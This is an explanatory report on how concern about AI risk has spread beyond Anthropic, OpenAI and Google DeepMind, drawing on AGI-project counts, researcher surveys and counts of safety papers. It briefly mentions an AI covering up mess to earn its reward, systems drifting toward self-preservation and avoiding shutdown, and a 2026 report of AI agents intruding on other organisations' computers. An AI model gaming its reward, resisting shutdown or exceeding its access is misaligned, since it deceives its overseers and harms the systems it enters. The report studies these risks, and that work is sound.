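# How concern about AI safety spreads from a few leading companies to the rest of the field

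## Who worried first, and what it means for concern to spread

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with misuse, such as a criminal asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. The most disputed part deals with systems that could do harm without anyone misusing them. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, many millions of times, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The system ends up with whatever habits earned the reward, and these may differ from what the developers wanted. The difference is a nuisance in a weak system, but some researchers fear it might be fatal in one that could out-plan its developers, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

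Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea of existential risk its academic form in *Existential Risks* (2002), which treats machine intelligence, like nanotechnology, as a technology that could determine whether humanity has a future. No existential catastrophe has happened, as the introductory website *Existential Risk* points out, so the case for worry about AI rests on argument and on small failures in present systems, and well-informed people disagree about it.

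Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said for years that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. They are a small part of the field, and it is much less clear how far their concern has spread to other companies and the many thousands of AI researchers.

### From a few writers to three companies

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves might quickly surpass human intelligence. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by mathematicians and science-fiction writers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety as a body of thought to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that the outcome could be so good or so bad that alignment research has to come before the powerful system does. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and holds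 that any superintelligence people build with current methods will escape control and kill everyone.

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the first of the three companies, in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. A year later Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create a safety and ethics review board, an unusual condition for such a sale, as NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported. Legg also brought up AGI and its dangers in job interviews to see how applicants reacted. He told TIME in 2023 that "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". Still, in the same interview he gave a 70% chance that he and others would, by 2028, solve the problem of making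 powerful systems behave as intended.

The worry reached a wider circle of scientists in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the conference, the letter and the founding of OpenAI under 2015. Grants from the institute set off a round of small technical safety projects in 2016, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a review of the field's budgets. The same review describes several key researchers leaving nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI, and it warns that the companies' high salaries made the field's growth look larger than it was. Part of the field's small workforce was therefore moving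 into two companies just as safety research was gaining some academic respectability.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among OpenAI's founders. According to evidence from their later court fight, they agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, ABC News reported. OpenAI's side said he was content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The jury sided with Altman, but the verdict does not settle what motivated the founders, since the judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. Fear of AI and a wish to shape it oneself are hard to separate in all three companies' histories, and Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*,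 found both in many of the companies' backers.

In 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It did a lot to make the subject respectable, because it hardly needed superintelligence at all. Its running example was a cleaning robot, and its five problems were ones that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could work on:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
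- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn what its owner wants without asking about every object on the floor.
- Safe exploration: it may try out new mopping strategies, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

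Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were among the group that left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021.

Most AI researchers were still unconvinced. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, both thought his forecast of human-level AI by about 2028 was "pretty crazy". In 2023 both abruptly changed their minds. That May they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, along with Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of other researchers and public figures. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who had shared their Turing Award and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. The statement is good evidence of what the signers believed, but it committed them to nothing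 specific, so it doesn't show what their companies were doing.

### How many projects took safety seriously

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) provides a rough starting point for measuring the spread. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched worldwide for projects trying to build AGI, found 45, and looked at what each had published about safety. Twelve projects were active on safety, 3 were moderate, 2 were dismissive, and 28 had no stated position (p. 25, as quoted by a participant in a 2020 forecasting contest held by the research organisation Ought).

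Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They define a project as "active" if it has dedicated efforts on AGI safety, "moderate" if it acknowledges the issues without such efforts, and "dismissive" if it argues that the concerns are mistaken. They recoded the original 45 projects, which changed the figures slightly, and searched more widely, finding 25 more projects that had been running in 2017.

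| Count | Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | No stated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as first published | 45 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| 2017, recoded in 2020 | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2017, with projects found later | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

The last two rows can be compared fairly because they are based on the same search methods. Between them, the active share rose from 23% to 25%, or two more projects in three years, while public interest in AI grew enormously. The moderate group quadrupled between the first row and the last, mostly because the later searches were more thorough.

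Where the active projects sat is more telling. Baum's 2017 report found company projects more likely to work on safety than academic ones, which mostly described their aim as advancing knowledge. In 2020 the gap was still there, though not a huge one: 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects were at least moderate on safety, against 5 of the 13 purely academic ones. (With numbers that small, one more academic project would nearly have closed it.)

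The count has serious weaknesses as a baseline. It gives a hobbyist's code repository the same weight as DeepMind. Thirty of the 72 projects in 2020 had around five full-time staff or fewer, while DeepMind and OpenAI, which were collaborating on safety research, were two of the four largest. Counting by staff instead of by project would show a larger share of the field engaged with safety. The count may also miss some safety work, because Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on public material, mostly in English, and accept that some projects may have worked on safety without saying so. They still read the data as a sign of widespread neglect, which seems right given that they found nothing on safety for more than half of the projects.

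The bigger problem is that Baum's figures describe the field just before the companies that now matter most came to dominate it. The population has since changed almost completely. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not exist in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully for an AGI project at Alibaba and found none, but Alibaba is now a major developer of general-purpose models. They also left out most work on deep learning, the technique behind every leading system now, unless AGI was a project's stated goal.

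### Awareness, agreement and practice

"Concern" can mean at least three things: knowing the safety arguments (awareness), accepting them (agreement), or acting on them (practice). Awareness may not lead naturally to agreement, or agreement to practice, though people often talk as if they do.

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, works on machine translation at a university. She has read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and teaches reward hacking to her second-year students. She also thinks that talk of extinction is overblown and draws money and attention away from harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and it is common among researchers in AI ethics, a separate tradition that focuses on fairness and accountability. Ines disagrees even though she is fully aware of the safety concerns, so explaining reward hacking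 to her again would be pointless.

Suppose a new model's behaviour then alarms her and she changes her mind. She still works on machine translation as before, because her grant is for it, her doctoral students need to finish their theses on it, and nobody in her department would know how to judge a paper on alignment.

A company can get stuck at the same point. Larkspur, also invented, has 200 staff and publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its chief executive signed the 2023 statement and meant it. But nobody at Larkspur tests models for dangerous abilities, because testing would delay the next release and the company has fourteen months of money left. A company can also adopt a safety practice without much internal agreement. When a large bank refuses to buy from Larkspur without a standard set of safety tests, Larkspur is running them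 within a few weeks, although its head of research thinks the whole subject is silly and half of its engineers have never come across the arguments.

Baum's categories include real versions of these cases. A "moderate" project acknowledges the problem but does no dedicated work on it, which was the chief executive's position before the bank called. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded a project as active if it did safety work, even if it also argued the usual concerns were misguided.

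Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set out a stricter test in Ought's contest. He imagined interviewing 2,000 top AI researchers, half from industry and half from universities. He would ask those whose work relates to AGI whether they broadly understand the safety community's main concerns, and whether they agree that at least one of those concerns is still unsolved and that nobody should build superintelligent AI until someone solves it. One commenter thought that researchers who understood the concerns would almost automatically agree, since most assume that there is plenty of time and that someone will fix the problems along the way. Shah agreed that understanding was the bigger obstacle but was less optimistic that agreement would follow. He also cautioned that many people will say safety is important because they think one should be careful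 with powerful technology in general, without much idea of why AI in particular might be dangerous.

The spread of concern is hard to measure. People may agree with a survey statement about AI safety while being barely aware of the issue. A safety framework, which is a company's published policy on testing its models for severe risks, is a promise the company may not keep.

### Leading labs, other developers and the research community

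The leading labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the longest public record of concern and the highest safety grades from outside groups. Other companies have similar ambitions. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, named the same three as companies with the stated goal of building AGI, but noted that Microsoft and Meta were doing similar research. The other developers are the remaining companies that build large general-purpose models, including Meta, xAI, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. The research community is everyone who publishes AI research, most of them in universities. It overlaps with the other two groups because company researchers publish too, and it is far larger than either. Roytburg and Miller collected more than 100,000 papers from just twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

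The leading labs are only months ahead of the other companies, so what the others think matters more than it would if the lead were many years. Suppose a leading lab finds that its new model can give real help to someone designing a pathogen, and blocks those answers. Eight months later, Larkspur publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Even if Larkspur has trained its model to refuse, users can remove the refusals on their own machines, and Larkspur cannot recall the copies. The lab's precaution has delayed access to that help by eight months. The delay may be valuable if someone uses the time to improve defences, but its length depends on companies that the lab does not control.

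The research community matters less directly, through its influence on companies and governments. Safer methods usually have some drawback, and Shah reasoned that a company will adopt them only if its decision-makers think they are necessary, which depends largely on what its senior researchers tell them. He expected governments to defer to prestigious experts in much the same way. He was not confident that those experts would become concerned about safety. At the end of the 2020 contest, he gave a 3% chance that most top researchers working on AGI already passed his test, and a 40% chance that they would do so only after 2100 or never.

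## What AI researchers know and believe about the risks

Shah's 3% was one person's guess about what top researchers thought in 2020. Since then, several teams have asked AI researchers directly, and their best-known results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, about half of the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. In another, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. Concern about AI can look mainstream or fringe depending on which figure is quoted alone.

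### The chance researchers give to a catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, polled AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest and the most quoted. The team contacted people who had published in the past year at six leading AI venues, and paid participants. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded in October 2023.

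Every respondent had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

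| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

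The figures in the third row are higher than those in the second, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all the ways put together. But different people answered the two versions, and a gap of four percentage points could be mostly chance. Because people answer in round numbers, a few extra answers of 10% are enough to double the median. Roughly four or five in ten respondents put the risk at 10% or more, whichever version they got, but the figures aren't precise measurements.

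Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, Bao and colleagues similarly found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

Ordinary AI researchers did not become more pessimistic between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, at least in the chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome. The median was 5% in both rounds, as it had been in 2016, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The year between the two rounds included ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement, and was the most public year of warnings up to then. The 2023 round covered more venues than the one before, but Grace and colleagues checked the respondents from the two original conferences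 separately and found that they held much the same views as the rest.

Support for safety research did grow. Grace and colleagues defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than at making AI more capable, and asked how much society should prioritise it compared with now. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted more. The figure was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of the rise therefore came before ChatGPT. (The 2016 figure rests on only 167 answers, but a jump of 19 points is too big to blame on that.)

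It is easy to say that society should do more, and answers to another set of questions suggest that saying so implies little about researchers' own priorities. Respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Apparently, many of the researchers who want more safety work also think that much of the concern about AI risks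 comes from misunderstanding.

### The one thing that worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London wanted to move away from forecasts. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server since January 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. They offered no payment and received 4,260 usable answers, or 4.3% of the invitations. The response rate they report is 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

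The researchers also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, putting some answers into two or three. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) was a more common worry than either alignment and control (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%, or about 125 people).

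The 3% figure is accurate but narrow. The category for general safety worries (1.6%) includes the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which most people would recognise as the same concern. There are also small categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and for people losing their agency to machines (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives at most 12%, because one answer can fall into several categories and some answers about advanced AI expressed only curiosity. At 12%, the worry that motivates the leading labs' founders would be about as common as the fear of criminals using AI, and at 3.4% it would be about a third as common. No worry comes close to a majority, so a low score for any single one is less informative than it seems.

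Among these researchers, 87% think the benefits of AI equal or outweigh the risks. Only 9% think the risks are greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey.

### How both results can be true

A computer vision researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will one day cause human extinction, and also think it almost certain that fake videos will distort an election in the next few years. Her answers to Grace and O'Donovan could differ without contradicting each other. If Grace asks her for the probability of extinction, she says 10% and is counted in the 47%. If O'Donovan asks for the one thing that worries her most, she may well say fake videos, because they are already here and she knows people who have fallen for them.

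Several differences between the surveys tend to make concern about extinction look higher in Grace's than in O'Donovan's. Grace's respondents were asked about extinction directly, while O'Donovan's had to raise it themselves. Grace's main extinction question also had no deadline, so it covered the whole future. Grace's sample consists of people who publish at the top AI venues, while O'Donovan's includes scientists from other fields who only use AI tools and social scientists who study AI.

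The best evidence that the surveys are compatible comes from Grace's own sample. She and her colleagues also asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, ahead of the manipulation of public opinion (79%). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh for extreme concern, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power over decisions came tenth. About half of the group see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something like it, yet the group ranked its worries in an order quite close to the one O'Donovan and colleagues found.

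It is harder to say whether a researcher who sees a 10% chance of everyone dying, but worries more about fake videos, is being reasonable. In expected deaths, that chance is as bad as the certain death of 800 million people, which ought to be the greater concern. Respondents may care much less about a distant danger than a near one, think somebody will fix the problem in time, or feel that they personally can't do anything about it. They may also write "10%" when they only mean that they can't rule something out. O'Donovan and colleagues take their results to show that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, whose dangers lie mainly in how people use it. Someone from the safety community could reply that researchers have accepted that AI might kill everyone but have not yet noticed what follows from that.

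These surveys cannot settle that, but the "can't rule it out" reading fits most of the data. It explains why so many researchers want more safety research while so few bring up extinction unprompted or think the problem especially worth working on now. Researchers widely agree that the risk is real enough to deserve attention, but few think it should come first. Neither team asked about holding off on superintelligent AI, which is the demanding part of Shah's test.

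### Whether they know the arguments

Beliefs about AI risk deserve more weight when the researchers who hold them have encountered the arguments, but only 10% of respondents to Grace's survey said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested awareness more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

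| Term | Had never heard of it, or only heard the name |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is the technical name for a core safety argument, that almost any goal favours gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In Field's paper, 63% of the experts had never heard of the term, about 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

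Even 63% probably overstates the ignorance. About four in ten of the same respondents knew at most the name of Markov random fields or empirical risk minimisation, which machine-learning students meet in textbooks. Research is specialised, and people forget what they don't use. Some respondents must also have accepted the idea without knowing what safety researchers call it, because 51% agreed when Field asked whether drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. Two thirds were at least somewhat familiar with the alignment problem itself.

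Most respondents (77%) said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% said that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone can think that the public worries too much about a risk and that specialists should still worry about it. Of the sample, 42% thought that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% thought that people can always turn an AI system off if it misbehaves.

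Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, one of the five "Concrete Problems", 15% thought that people can always turn an AI system off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the research could spread concern, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about the risks, rather than the other way round. And the sample includes a handful of safety researchers, mostly recruited through a safety fellowship, who naturally score high on both familiarity and concern. Field also tried giving people short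 readings about AI risk, which barely changed anyone's views.

### The argument over framing

The strongest criticism of the AI Impacts survey is that it created the worry it was meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of extinction inherently promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for predictions treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey, and both also fund work on AI safety.

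AI Impacts gives a partial answer in its *FAQ*. Everyone who finished the survey was asked two of four versions of a question about an extinction-like outcome, and the answers were similar across all four. This rules out one clumsily worded question as the cause of the result. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because all four versions raise the possibility of extinction and ask for a percentage.

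There is good reason to think that the percentage format matters. Karger and colleagues, who ran a large forecasting tournament on existential risks, asked college graduates to estimate the risk from AI in two ways. Graduates who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and the two sets of answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues report this result themselves and accept that their respondents may have some of the same weakness, although people who work with numbers may have less of it. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If the high answers were just a beginner's error with small probabilities, one would expect the reverse. (Again, though, worried people may simply think about it more.)

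In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who answered, 36% agreed. Unlike Grace's survey, this one didn't ask for percentages, and it asked a different community about an outcome that could fall short of extinction. The result suggests that asking for percentages inflated Grace's figures somewhat but was not the only source of the concern.

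The framing of O'Donovan's question also affected the results. Respondents could name only one worry, so a risk that was everyone's third choice would score close to zero. The team also had to decide where to draw the line between alignment and existential risk, and they present the 3% as a "corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers. They have a point of view, just as AI Impacts does. It makes sense to use Grace's question to measure whether researchers dismiss the risk, and O'Donovan's to measure whether it is on their minds.

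### Who chose to answer

Low response rates make framing matter more. About 85% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply, and their views are unknown. If all of them would have put the chance of extinction below 10%, the share of the whole community putting it at 10% or above would drop from about half to around 7%. That assumption is implausible, but it can't be ruled out from the answers alone. The problem is worse for O'Donovan's survey, where 96% of the invitations produced no usable response.

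These surveys could overstate concern if people worried about AI are more likely to answer them. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents and revealing little about the content beforehand, and most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. Only a small share of respondents had thought hard about smarter-than-human AI, which also suggests that enthusiasts were not heavily overrepresented. Dietterich's refusal shows how sceptics might drop out once they see the questions. But 95% of respondents finished, so few can have quit partway through, though that figure may not count people who read the questions and answered none. O'Donovan and colleagues say their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative, and describe no comparable checks.

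Answers from groups that people join because of their interest in the subject show how much selection can matter. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a similar question before a private meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among the audience at a Harvard University event on the topic, who answered a version of Grace's main question before anyone on stage had spoken.

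| Group | Year of answers | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting), in Karger's tournament | 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Published AI researchers, surveyed by Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2% | Extremely bad result of high-level machine intelligence |
| Published AI researchers, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 5% or 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
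| AI safety leaders | 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |

The outcomes are not identical, since extinction alone is a stricter test than extinction or disempowerment, and the later groups had seen more of what AI can do. The order is still clear. People who devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe can be expected to think it likely, so the safety leaders' 25% shows what that community believes but is no evidence that the belief has spread. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* likens one group of forecasters to junior members of the safety community. Three quarters of that group gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, well above any of the shares among Grace's broader group.

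The same caution applies to a much larger panel of specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and, on average, estimated that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments take no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

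This sounds far worse than Grace's 5%, but much of the difference comes from the broad definition of "catastrophic." It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so a very expensive run of cyberattacks would count as well as human extinction. Some panel members also nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts may be more worried than most.

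The panel offers another check on the gap between the 3% and the half, because its members answered both kinds of question. The panel gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Yet when members were asked for the three risks that concerned them most, even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. Each member could name only three, so leaving a risk out did not necessarily mean they thought it was minor.

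### Universities and companies

The surveys provide little evidence on whether company researchers are more concerned than academic ones. In O'Donovan's sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report a difference on existential risk. Believing that AGI is inevitable, as 51% of the sample did, was a better predictor of that worry. Among those who believed it, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

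Field's survey shows a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27), and slightly less that technical researchers should be concerned about them (3.71 against 3.95). But they were also less inclined to think that safety work wastes time. Fewer than 20 industry respondents took part, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The two groups differed much less from each other than from the safety researchers, who scored 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated.

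This doesn't necessarily contradict Baum's finding that company projects were more likely than academic ones to work on safety, since Baum looked at what projects did and these surveys measure what respondents agree with. A bigger problem is that the surveys treat industry as a single category, which groups an alignment researcher at Anthropic with someone who builds fraud-detection models at an insurance company. The averages therefore can't show whether concern has spread from the leading labs to other developers. Chinese companies are especially hard to assess because only 8% of the O'Donovan respondents who named a country worked in China, and the questionnaire was in English.

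### Answers from before and after the events of 2026

All of these surveys took place before the summer of 2026. O'Donovan's paper is dated 2026, but its answers were twenty months old when it came out, and Grace's are from 2023. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that, since the surveys, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have intruded on other organisations' computer systems, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower development. Opinions about how far off AGI is are probably the most out of date. In an earlier survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which gave them a good reason not to worry about it.

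In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately pace automated AI development. They warned of a real risk that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Thinking Machines, a younger company outside the three leading labs. The statement is strong evidence that many people inside these companies are worried. But a petition has no response rate, and it is unknown how many people saw this one and decided not to sign.

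A newer survey of researchers points in the same direction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The nearest comparison is from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. A move from about a third to more than half in three years would be large, and it would put researchers close to the American public, of whom between 55% and 77% told pollsters in 2026 that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. The comparison is loose, though, because Grace's respondents were judging AI progress as a whole, which includes their own work. Frontier development happens at a handful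 of companies, and researchers elsewhere can more easily favour a slowdown that others would have to make.

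## How much published AI research is about safety

Publications are a better guide than surveys to what researchers work on, because writing a safety paper takes months. At the leading machine-learning conferences, the share of papers about safety rose from less than 1% around 2020 to between 6% and 8% now. Across all AI research, the share is around 2% or 3%. Most of the new conference papers on safety come from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation, and most of the papers cover topics that are also useful for building ordinary chatbots.

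### Two counts at the leading conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, the most prominent of which are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 classification used a language model to label all 55,794 papers accepted at these three conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes (safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or everything else) and put 2,328 in safety.

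*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covered ten conferences, including three on AI ethics. A model first kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics. It then followed longer instructions to remove papers that mentioned these concerns only in passing. This left 2,182 of the 3,172 possible safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) |
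|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | not covered |

The figures in the two columns are close, but they are not independent. The three conferences are among the ten, and both teams used DeepSeek models and nearly identical sets of four classes. Silva and Oduro also ran a second model, from a different developer, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass, but less well on whether the concern was central to a paper (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The trend is steep enough that this disagreement matters little,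 but each year's figure is approximate.

The big jump in published safety research came between 2023 and 2024. Papers take several months to write and review, so any effects of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, would appear at roughly that time. Most of the rise in support for safety research in the AI Impacts surveys had already happened, so researchers apparently approved of safety work for years before many of them did any.

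### What counts as a safety paper

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, deliberately defines safety research broadly, as any research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety but bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro count only work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, because that is roughly what the companies' own safety frameworks cover. Three invented papers illustrate how much the choice of definition matters.

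| Paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign recognition that stickers cannot fool | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| Removing gender bias from a tool that screens job applicants | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas | Safety | Safety | Safety |

ETO's definition of AI safety research is broad, but it normally excludes research agendas, so even "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might not count.

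Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They classified most of the remaining "safety" papers as being about reliability or as unrelated to either safety or ethics. Each team labeled about 3% of its full collection as safety, but the papers they chose were largely different.

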